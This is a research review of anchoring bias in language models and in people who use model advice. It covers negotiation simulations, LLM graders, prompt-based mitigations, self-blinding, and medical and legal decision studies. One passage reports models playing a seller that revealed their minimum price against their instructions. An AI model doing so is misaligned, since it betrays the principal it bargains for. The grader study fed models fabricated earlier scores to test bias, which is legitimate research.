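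The correlation in the first row has little to do with anchoring. Buyers who made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, and the final quantities also differed because of demand. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation for quantity falls to about a third. Sellers didn't know the demand and opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two cases, so their opening quantities could predict little about the final ones.

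With demand held constant, payments followed the opening offer more closely than quantities did, whichever side made it. This fits the idea that anchors have the most influence where a model has no firm answer of its own. A model can calculate the most profitable quantity from the demand and the prices, and return to it whatever the other side proposes, but it can't calculate how to divide the profit in the same way. Liang and Xu themselves treat the difference only as a description of how the two terms changed during bargaining.

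The payment correlations may still overstate the influence of the opening offer. They combine nine models that bargain very differently, and four settings for how much each side loses from delay. In negotiations with themselves, Alibaba's Qwen models left 70 percent of the profit to the buyer on average, while OpenAI's left 40 percent. If models that open with low payments also end with low ones, opening and final payments will be correlated across models even if changing one model's opening would have no effect on its final payment. Larger orders also cost more, so some of the payment correlation comes from differences in quantity.

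The split of the profit hardly depended on who made the first offer. The buyer got 54.1 percent when it went first and 52.8 percent when the seller did. The cost of delay mattered much more. When the prompt made delay much more expensive for the buyer, the buyer got 40.2 percent, compared with a theoretical prediction of about 13 percent. When delay was much more expensive for the seller, the buyer got 70.9 percent, compared with a prediction of about 91 percent. Both results were closer to an even split than predicted, as one would expect of models that tend to meet in the middle.

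### How people bargain over the same house

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment. Both sides knew the asking price was $240,000 and what similar houses nearby had sold for. The seller valued the house at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000. Each model negotiated with itself 100 times.

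People's median price was $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. The pattern was nearly the same when the two sides could exchange only numbers.

The models settled further below the asking price than people did. But the asking price was the same in every negotiation, so the comparison can't show whether models or people are more anchored to it. Shah and colleagues use "anchor" differently, to mean the level around which one side's own offers cluster. All the model buyers had an anchor of this kind at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept.

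Several of the models disclosed their minimum price early when they played the seller, against their instructions. That disclosure is a simpler explanation than anchoring, because a buyer who knows that the seller will take $225,000 has no reason to offer more. People drew out information by listening and asking probing questions, which made up 30 percent of their strategies and less than 5 percent of any model's.

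Shah and colleagues then changed how strong each side's position was, for example by giving the seller other interested buyers or the buyer a pressing need to move. This made little difference to the prices the models agreed on. When the prompt described the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $235,000 and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000, whichever side was stronger.

The prompts may have contributed to these results. In the scenarios with unequal positions, they gave the buyer a target price of $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum. A buyer that simply offered its target price would make the same offer in every scenario, anchored on a number in its own instructions rather than on anything the seller said. Giving the buyer a target of $228,000 in some runs would test this.

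Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, which is weak evidence. Liang and Xu tested a wider range and found that the strongest models captured 98.9 percent of the two sides' possible combined profit, compared with 91 percent for the weakest.

### Value, beliefs and concessions

Most of these experiments give the buyer a firm limit, which narrows what a high opening offer can change. If the prompt states that a camera is worth $500 to the buyer, an opening of $550 gives the buyer no reason to revise that value. A higher final price must then come mainly from what the buyer believes about the seller or how much it concedes. The buyers in Takenami and colleagues' experiment had a target price but no limit. The researchers calculated a limit only afterwards, to score the results. The buyers had to decide for themselves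 how far above the target they would go, so the seller's opening could also have changed what they were willing to pay. This may be one reason the effects were so large.

A model given a stated limit can still misjudge what a deal is worth. In the supply-chain negotiations, the buyer had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. One side took a loss in 36.2 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, usually because the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The largest models from the three companies never made this mistake when bargaining with copies of themselves. Nobody has checked whether the weaker models accept more losses after a high opening offer, though the records of these negotiations could be used to find out.

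Final prices alone can't separate the three effects. Researchers could copy the conversation after the first offer and ask the model in the copy what the item is worth to the buyer and what the seller's lowest price probably is. The original negotiation would continue without the questions or answers, so they wouldn't affect it. If the first offer changes the final price but neither estimate, it affects the price through concessions.

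Another test would end every negotiation with the same final offer. Suppose the seller opens at $520 or $550 and then makes a last offer of $450, which the buyer can only accept or refuse. Whichever opening it saw, the buyer should accept if its limit is $500 and refuse if its limit is $440. If it accepts more often after the higher opening, the opening has changed how it judges the same deal. The satisfaction scores suggest that this could happen, since $450 is a bigger discount from $550.

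An experimenter could remove the opening price's information about the seller's costs by telling the buyer in the prompt that dice determined it. If the opening price still changed the buyer's estimate of the seller's lowest acceptable price, that change would be anchoring. A higher opening price might still raise the final price because the buyer splits the difference, even after being told that the number is random.

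### Opening offers as a learned tactic

If the other side splits the difference, a more extreme opening offer always gets a better price. Every $3 that a buyer takes off its first offer lowers the final price by $1, provided the seller's reply stays the same. The main limit is the risk that the seller walks away. A model that learned from the results of many negotiations should therefore discover extreme openings first and, soon afterwards, that they can lose the deal.

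Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, observed this sequence. Reinforcement learning changes a model so that it produces more of whatever earned a high score. They trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer of 802 products, against an untrained copy of the same model as the seller. When the buyer's budget was above the seller's cost, a deal earned

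reward = (budget − price) ÷ (budget − cost).

The buyer earned a reward of 1 for pushing the seller down to the seller's cost, 0 for paying its full budget or failing to agree, and −1 for offering more than its budget. The reward didn't depend on the opening offer itself.

Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds of training, its opening offers fell sharply. Between rounds 12 and 20, negotiations became long and often failed because sellers refused such low offers. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and negotiations succeeded more often. From round 30 to round 60, its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90 percent of negotiations succeeded. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to better persuasion.

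In one example, a beauty product has a list price of $70 and the buyer has a budget of $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, which it called its best offer, and got the product for that price. Its opening was $40 lower and its final price was $26 lower. If the seller's first reply had been the same, splitting the difference would explain $20 of that drop. The rest would have to come from a lower reply by the seller or from the buyer's refusal to go higher.

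On products it hadn't seen before, the trained buyer captured 84 percent of the bargaining range in completed deals, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting. Both reached a deal about 92 percent of the time. But the trained buyer had practised against the same seller, so using GPT-5.4 as the seller is a tougher test. Against that seller, the trained buyer captured 41 percent and reached a deal 75 percent of the time, while a GPT-5.4 buyer captured 18 percent and reached a deal 91 percent of the time. If failed deals count as zero, the trained buyer still averaged about 31 percent and the GPT-5.4 buyer about 17 percent. Losing a quarter of possible deals may be acceptable to a buyer who can try another shop, but not to one who needs a particular item soon.

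Against a seller prompted to refuse nearly all offers, the trained buyer captured only 13 percent of the range in completed deals, and GPT-5.4 captured less than 2 percent. An extreme first offer works mostly against sellers who are willing to lower their price.

Liu and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain comes from the opening offer. They could make the trained buyer open at $30 instead of $10 and let it choose every later offer. If it still got the product for about $30, most of the gain would come from persuasion and firmness. Their results do show that a model can learn the tactic from prices alone, without instructions to anchor.

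Some general-purpose models also make aggressive first offers. In the supply-chain experiment, Gemini-3-Pro as a buyer claimed 82 to 92 percent of the profit in its first offer, at a price only 4 to 6 percent above the supplier's cost. It got 66.7 percent of the profit on average against the largest models from OpenAI and Alibaba. It got 53.9 percent against itself, and all of those negotiations ended in a deal.

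## Attempts to reduce anchoring

When researchers warned GPT-4o buyers that the seller would open high, the buyers recovered only a small part of what the tactic had cost them. Researchers have also tried warnings on other tasks, and have had models reason for longer, give several estimates, read two opposite anchors, or answer before seeing the anchor.

### Instructions to ignore the number

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI models questions from an online prediction game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be at 1 pm on Sunday. The prompt included a useful fact, that it had been 68°F at that time a week earlier, and another player's guess of either 60°F or 76°F. For the 12 questions with guesses like these, they tried four changes to the prompt, asking the model to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the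 guess, or to reflect on its reasoning and correct it.

The table shows average anchoring indices calculated from their results.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| General principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Instruction to ignore the guess | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the changes noticeably reduced anchoring in GPT-4, and each left GPT-4o at least as anchored as before. A model can reasonably give another player's guess some weight, unless it has been told to ignore the guess. The instruction to ignore it also called the player an expert, which may have made the guess harder to dismiss. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, so both models are now old.

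A warning was more useful in automated grading, where one model scores another's work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below the pass mark of 4, but the prompt presented it as genuine. Of 192,000 requests, 185,271 produced a valid score. The note reliably lowered the scores that seven of the models gave. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B's scores did not reliably change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

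A note that gives a text's earlier failing score may lower a model's score without pulling it toward the earlier one. On one piece of creative writing, the note cut GPT-4.1's average score from 5.00 to 4.36, but the probabilities for the first digit of its score hardly changed as the earlier score rose from 1.0 to 3.9. The model may have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before, regardless of the earlier score.

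The researchers tested two countermeasures on GPT-4.1, using a summary as the text this time. In one, they asked the model to analyze each grading criterion step by step. In the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and any mention of revision.

| Prompt | Score without the note | Score with the note | Rise in score per extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
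| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.01 |

The last column is an anchoring index. The warning removed the number's anchoring effect, but the note still lowered the score by 0.46 points, slightly more than it did with the standard prompt. Step-by-step analysis nearly doubled the anchoring effect. These results come from a single text, so they may not hold for others.

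The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages against compliance rules. On 219 messages, including a wrong earlier label in the prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the label. Step-by-step analysis lowered accuracy to 68.0 percent without the label and 62.6 percent with it. On another 222 messages, which an earlier classifier had got wrong, the warning helped but didn't remove the label's effect. With the warning, the model corrected 29.7 percent of the errors when the prompt left out the wrong label and 22.5 percent when the prompt included it. Without the warning, it corrected 21.6 and 11.3 percent.

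Instructions have had mixed results in professional tasks too. No instruction removed the order effect in the Polish criminal cases, and telling models to begin by extracting the facts lowered triage scores. A short warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 6 points on exam questions that suggested a wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues tried three prompts on six models whose simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy in all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Telling them to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points, and telling them to separate objective from subjective information lowered it in four of the six. The first prompt might also improve diagnoses with unbiased patients, but the comparison didn't include any.

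### Longer reasoning and debate

Newer models can reason at length before they answer, and most comparisons so far favour them. DeepSeek-R1 was less anchored than GPT-4o on factual questions, QwQ-32B lost less to a high opening offer than did the model it was built on, and a flawed list of diagnoses reduced GPT-5's accuracy less at higher reasoning settings. But turning reasoning on lowered every model's triage score on whole generated conversations.

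*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested reasoning more directly by giving models increasingly large reasoning budgets. The extra reasoning did not reduce anchoring, and the reasoning version of a model family was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. The study used only five anchoring questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Asking the model to restate the anchor before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions, though it raised anchoring in DeepSeek-V3. Even if the instruction had no effect, the results on all five questions would move in the same direction one time in sixteen, so the reduction could be due to chance.

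Huang and colleagues had two small models set out a standard for judging each question before answering it. When the prompt asked whether the quantity was higher or lower than some number, this reduced the share of anchored questions from 38.3 to 19.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.3 to 34.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. After an irrelevant slot-machine number, which should not affect the answer, the share rose from 29.0 to 33.3 percent for Llama and from 35.0 to 50.0 percent for Qwen. That rise may not mean more anchoring, because the slot-machine measure also rises when answers become more erratic. Giving the models another turn to refine their answers raised the overall share of anchored questions in both.

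Others have had copies of a model debate each other. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, simulated a medical team with GPT-4 Turbo in every role. One copy gave a first diagnosis, another played devil's advocate, and a third summarised the discussion. Larger teams added either a specialist or a senior doctor who looked for cognitive biases. Each team discussed 16 cases that real doctors had misdiagnosed, five times each. The first diagnosis was wrong in every run. After the discussion, the three-member team was right in 64 percent of runs, the team with the specialist in 69 percent and the team with the senior doctor in 76 percent. Three human doctors who read the same cases were right 48 percent of the time.

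It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the debate. Ke and colleagues prompted the first copy to make swift assumptions, which probably made its diagnoses worse than GPT-4 Turbo's usual ones. The team could also give two final diagnoses, while the first copy gave only one. Ke and colleagues didn't compare the teams with a single copy asked for its two best diagnoses.

The devil's advocate's task was also easier because the first diagnosis was always wrong. Suppose first diagnoses are right in 80 of 100 ordinary cases. A debate that corrects 76 percent of the 20 wrong ones fixes about 15, but it does more harm than good if it also overturns more than 15 of the 80 correct ones. Ke and colleagues could not measure how often the debate overturns correct diagnoses, because their cases included none.

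### Several estimates instead of one

The average of several guesses by the same person can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang tried this with models by asking for five weighted estimates in one answer and taking their weighted average. The results depended on the model and the task. In one test, the prompt stated what had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 percent.

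| Test | Change when the model gave five estimates |
|---|---|
| Random number, Qwen3-8B | Index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 |
| Random number, gpt-oss-120b | Index rose from 0.039 to 0.197 |
| Random number, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No confirmed change |
| Random status quo or default label | No confirmed change in any model |
| Independent adviser's recommendation | Smaller effect in gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
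| Known outcome, gpt-oss-120b | Error rose by 10.7 percentage points |
| Known outcome, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Error fell by 4.2 percentage points |

The smaller effect of the adviser's recommendation isn't clearly an improvement, because a model should take informed advice into account.

Simple arithmetic could explain why the method helped one model and hurt another. Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and about 67. A model that knows the answer has an index of 0 when it gives one estimate. If it has to give five, it might list 100 four times and the anchor once. With equal weights, its averages are 110 after the high anchor and about 93.3 after the low one:

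log anchoring index = ln(110 ÷ 93.3) ÷ ln(150 ÷ 66.7) ≈ 0.20

That is almost exactly gpt-oss-120b's index. Nobody seems to have checked whether its lists look like this, but asking for alternatives could bring the anchor into an answer that would otherwise have left it out. Qwen3-8B nearly copied the anchor when it gave one estimate, so any other numbers on its list would dilute the anchor's effect.

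The order of the estimates may matter too. In a small pilot on four probability problems without anchors, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 percentage points when it gave one estimate and 19.3 when it gave five in any order. It was 7.3 points when the model committed to one estimate before listing five in ascending order. On four other problems with irrelevant anchors, having GPT-4o-mini give several estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 reduced the gap between its answers after high and low anchors from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, perhaps because the unfamiliar scale made the anchor harder to copy. Both results need repeating with more problems.

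### A high and a low anchor together

Lou and Sun had more success when they put both players' guesses in the same prompt. On 8 of the 12 questions, GPT-4's answer was then close to its answer when the prompt contained no guess. For the temperature in Ottawa, it answered 68°F with no guess and 68.5°F on average with both.

But 68 is also the midpoint of 60 and 76, so a model that averaged the two guesses would have done just as well. The other four questions help separate these explanations, because the two guesses did not fall on opposite sides of GPT-4's original answer. On one of them, GPT-4 answered 6 without a guess, 9 or 11.7 with a single guess and step-by-step reasoning, and 10 with both guesses. On all four, its answer with both guesses was within 5 percent of the midpoint between its two single-guess answers. GPT-4 was probably still anchored on both guesses, and on the other eight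 questions their effects cancelled out.

A second anchor can therefore make an estimate worse. Suppose a flat is worth 300,000 and a model's own estimate is correct, but it gives every suggested price a weight of 0.3. If it sees only a suggestion of 280,000, it answers

0.7 × 300,000 + 0.3 × 280,000 = 294,000.

If it also sees a suggestion of 400,000, it answers

0.4 × 300,000 + 0.3 × 280,000 + 0.3 × 400,000 = 324,000.

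The midpoint of the two suggestions is 340,000, well above the flat's value, and the second suggestion has increased the error from 6,000 to 24,000.

We would have to know the right answer already to place two anchors evenly around it. In court and in bargaining, each side chooses its own number and can move the midpoint by choosing a more extreme one. If the higher suggestion were 500,000, this model would add another 30,000 to its estimate. The German law students had the same weakness, and gave longer sentences when either side demanded more.

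### Recording an estimate before revealing the anchor

Another approach is to withhold the suggestion until the model has recorded its own estimate. That estimate has to come from a separate conversation that never included the suggestion, because a model uses everything in its prompt to compute its answer.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared leaving information out with telling a model to ignore it. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with or without the person's race and gender. Adding these details changed GPT-4.1's odds of answering yes by a typical factor of about 47. The factor was about 100 when the prompt also told the model to ignore the details, and about 10,000 when it told the model to answer as if it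 didn't know them. The factors are this large partly because the model was often almost certain of its answer, so many of these changes in odds wouldn't have changed the answer itself.

Christian and Mazor followed the original case with a version that omitted race and gender, in the same conversation, and told the model to consider only that version. Its answers no longer reliably favoured any group, but they were further from its blind answers (those it gave without ever seeing race or gender) than if it had received no instruction.

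Letting the model consult a fresh copy of itself, which saw only the edited case, worked much better. The original model usually adopted the copy's answer, but in disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 did so in 83 percent of cases when that answer favoured the user and in 76 percent when it didn't. Recording the copy's answer directly is therefore safer than letting a model that has seen the suggestion report it. These experiments didn't include numerical anchors, but a blind copy couldn't use a number it never received either.

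Passing a finished conversation to a second model doesn't remove the suggestion from the transcript. Zuo and colleagues had their six models interview the patient and then gave the transcript to o1-mini for the final diagnosis. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the interviewer, accuracy with biased patients rose from 25.0 to 63.7 percent. Accuracy with neutral patients also rose, from 64.0 to 78.5 percent, because o1-mini is better at diagnosis. The patient's wrong belief still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, compared with 39 before. With GPT-4o as the interviewer, the drop grew from 8.5 to 12.4 points. When o1-mini conducted the interview itself, the drop was only 2.1 points, so the other models' replies may have strengthened the patient's case.

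Withholding the suggestion from the model prevents both anchoring on it and deference to whoever made it, but only in the first estimate. Withholding it doesn't correct the model's other mistakes, and the suggestion may still reach the model indirectly. An asking price can influence a valuation through the prices of comparable homes, and a clinician's suspicion can determine which test results are in the file.

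Letting a model revise its first estimate after it sees the anchor can undo the benefit of making that estimate first. If a model revised its valuation of a flat the way Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its T-shirt prices, it would move almost all the way to the asking price. Software can avoid this by combining the model's first valuation with the asking price, using a fixed weight estimated from past sales, instead of asking the model to reconsider. Diagnoses can't be averaged like this, but a clinician can compare the model's original list with their own.

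In a valuation, delaying the asking price does almost no harm, because the model receives it a moment later. Delay can do more harm when the model has to decide what information to collect. A clinician who suspects a blood clot may have noticed something that isn't in the file, and a model that isn't told about the suspicion may never request the right test. Suggestions also often come with facts. A prosecutor's closing speech contains evidence as well as a sentencing demand, so withholding the whole speech would remove evidence that the model needs for its first estimate.

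No experiment in law seems to have tested this procedure with a sentencing demand or a damages claim. In medicine, Lopez and colleagues recommend it for models that conform easily. Several medical studies had models make a diagnosis before they were shown someone else's opinion, but these studies measured how often the models then switched to that opinion. None seems to have compared the accuracy of the final decisions when the same suggestion came before the first diagnosis and when it came after.

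The T-shirt pricing experiment comes closest to testing whether models are anchored less when they answer before seeing a suggestion. It gave the same suggested prices either in the first prompt or after the model had recommended its own price. Suggestions given later moved GPT-5.4 Mini less and Haiku more than those in the first prompt, but they also came with a challenge to the model's first answer, so timing alone may not explain the difference. The experiment had no correct price, so it can't show which order led to better recommendations.

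In bargaining, a model acting as the buyer could record what the item is worth and the most it will pay before it sees the seller's first offer. Most of the simulations already give the buyer a limit in the prompt, but none seems to have tested whether a limit the model sets for itself protects it from a high opening price. The buyer would still have to read the offer before replying, and it could still split the difference with the seller whenever the resulting price was below its limit.

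## People who decide with a model's advice

When a person consults a model, either one's answer can anchor the other's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues saw signs that doctors' answers anchored the model's, and suspected that the model's answers also anchored the doctors'. They had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors read the model's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and could then revise them.

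Doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, 85 percent when the model gave its analysis first, and 82 percent when it gave its analysis second. The model alone scored 87 percent. The overall difference between the two orders wasn't statistically significant, though doctors who saw the model's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

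The prompt instructed the model to analyse each case independently, but the doctors' answers seem to have influenced it. In a sample of 29 cases where the model had received a doctor's three diagnoses, its output included all three in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent in 29 matched cases where it hadn't received them. The model listed five diagnoses, so it could add the doctor's without dropping its own top choices. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the model became less accurate.

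### Keeping or changing an answer

Chanda and colleagues measured how doctors respond to a model's answer after forming their own. In their 2026 experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made and the passages cited by CORA, a system that searches medical texts and has a language model answer from the passages it finds. They could then change their own answer.

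Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians replaced 110 wrong answers with right ones and 23 right answers with wrong ones. Two measures of reliance show how they treated good and bad advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers replaced with CORA's right one ÷ all cases where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right = 110 ÷ 171 ≈ 64.3%

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong = 31 ÷ 48 ≈ 64.6%

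Ideally, both scores would be 100 percent. A physician who always deferred to CORA would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never changed an answer would score the reverse. These physicians gave up their first answer in 64.3 percent of the cases where CORA was right and 35.4 percent of the cases where it was wrong, so they weren't simply copying it.

The physicians still got fewer answers right than they would have by copying CORA. Of the 219 cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 171 (78 percent), and the physicians ended up right in 141 (64 percent). By that count they trusted CORA too little, even though they also gave up about a third of their own right answers when CORA contradicted them.

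Chanda and colleagues point out that some of the improvement could come from answering twice rather than from CORA. Their counts suggest this effect was small, because in the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician ended up with the right answer. But these questions were probably harder than average, and CORA's wrong answer may have kept physicians from finding the right one.

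Citations made a large difference. Before making their final choice, physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after being wrong | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

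A passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think such passages made wrong answers look verified. But they didn't vary the citations, and the physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more willing to see support in the passage. The second row covers only 48 decisions. An experiment that randomly paired the same wrong answer with a relevant passage, an irrelevant one or none would show how much the citation itself matters.

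### Wrong suggestions and shared mistakes

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed each conversation and produced possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see them only in randomly chosen consultations.

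When doctors could see the assistant's suggestions, their three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations, compared with 62.3 percent when they couldn't. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of consultations if the doctor could see it and 38.8 percent if not, so about 70 percent of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The 17-point difference may be due to the assistant's influence, but it wasn't statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in the odds of agreement to a fivefold increase. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

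The 38.8 percent may also reflect the doctor's influence on the assistant. The assistant had only the information that came up in the conversation, which depended on the doctor's questions. A doctor who suspects asthma and asks mainly about wheezing gives the assistant evidence for asthma, so both can make the same error even if neither is shown the other's diagnosis. Alternatively, some cases may mislead everyone. Giving the assistant a conversation led by a different doctor would help separate these explanations.

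The way a model presents its advice may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, while the other two groups did not do reliably better.

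When the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists gave it 63.3 percent of the time if the explanation was correct and 80 percent if the explanation was also wrong. With little or no explanation, the corresponding figures were 25.0 and 30.6 percent. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4 percent of the time. The high rates with a ranked list are surprising because doctors list alternatives partly to avoid settling too early on one disease.

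But GPT-4 answered separately for each format, and its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the bare diagnosis and four with the step-by-step reasoning. The seven may include mistakes that radiologists often make unaided. Counting how often the group without help gave the same wrong diagnoses would show whether the list itself caused the errors.

Earlier trust in a model can make its wrong advice more harmful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Twelve of the next forty were wrong, and on those, inexperienced readers were right 19.8 percent of the time and very experienced readers 45.5 percent. Both groups were right about 80 percent of the time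 when the suggestion was correct. Experience gave some protection here, unlike in the German sentencing experiments.

A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors adopted a chatbot's assessments wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. But a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily miss a few wrong diagnoses that doctors took from the chatbot.

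### Jurors, mock judges and real judges

In Japan, lay judges decide sentences together with professional judges, and might one day also get advice from an AI system. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested whose advice people would prefer in two online experiments with 1,735 and 1,731 participants. Each participant read about a murder and chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). They also read that a veteran judge recommended one of these outcomes and an AI system recommended the other. Swapping the two recommendations made no reliable difference to participants' choices in either experiment, even when the case included mitigating circumstances, such as a victim who had regularly beaten the defendant.

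The participants therefore showed no preference for the human judge, but we can't tell whether either recommendation influenced them. If the judge and the AI system each moved the average answer by two points in opposite directions, the effects would cancel, and the result would look the same as if everyone had ignored both. Adding a group that received no recommendations wouldn't distinguish these cases, because its average could match in either one. A better comparison would have both the judge and the AI system recommend prison in one group and a suspended sentence in another.

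Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it helps to judge a case before seeing an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw ratings from a fictitious AI system, whose rating in the third case contradicted the witnesses. In that case, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged afterwards. In the other two cases the AI's ratings were correct, and seeing them first helped. Of those who saw the ratings first, 63.2 percent judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of those who judged first.

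Judging first protected people less than the gap in the third case suggests, because the 66.2 percent describes people who had not yet seen the wrong advice. Once they saw it and could confirm or change their rating, only 43.2 percent chose the right one, compared with 34.2 percent at the same step in the group that saw the advice first. That difference wasn't statistically significant. An independent first judgment, like a model's first estimate, is useful mainly if someone records it.

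Few participants adopted the wrong rating outright. When they could confirm or change it, 25 of the 150 ended up with the AI's rating, 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium". Some of those 67 may have been compromising between the witnesses and the AI. Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with a scale from 0 to 100, and concluded from both experiments that wrong advice does the most harm when it comes first. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two other studies in which people followed an algorithm's recommendation more closely if they saw it before making a provisional judgment.

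Much of the evidence on real judges concerns statistical risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or reoffend. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one experiment followed a pretrial tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many decisions the tool changed, because judges may often have made the same decision without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary results from a field experiment in which giving a judge such scores had little overall effect.

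People also follow recommendations selectively. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research in which judges rejected recommended alternatives to jail more often for Black defendants. An average rate of agreement can therefore hide differences between groups of defendants.

A search system can influence a sentencing decision without recommending a sentence. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023), law students gave harsher sentences after a search system showed them similar cases with harsh sentences. Cases with light sentences had no significant effect. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since precedents are relevant to sentencing, but a student who sees only harsh cases gets a distorted picture of normal practice.

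### A second opinion that repeats the first

The two anchors can reinforce each other. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient probably has a blood clot in the lung, enters that diagnosis along with the symptoms, and asks a model for its opinion. The model replies that a clot is the most likely explanation. If the doctor treats the reply as an independent second opinion, they become more confident, although the reply may mostly repeat the diagnosis they entered.

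In an illustrative example, a doctor suspects a clot in 100 patients, and 60 of them have one. A model that isn't told of the doctor's suspicion diagnoses a clot in 80 percent of the patients who have one and 20 percent of those who don't. A model that is told diagnoses a clot in 95 percent of the patients who have one and 85 percent of those who don't.

| | Model hasn't seen the doctor's diagnosis | Model has seen it |
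|---|---|---|
| Agrees, patient has a clot | 48 | 57 |
| Agrees, patient has no clot | 8 | 34 |
| Disagrees, patient has a clot | 12 | 3 |
| Disagrees, patient has no clot | 32 | 6 |
| Probability of a clot when the model agrees | 86% | 63% |

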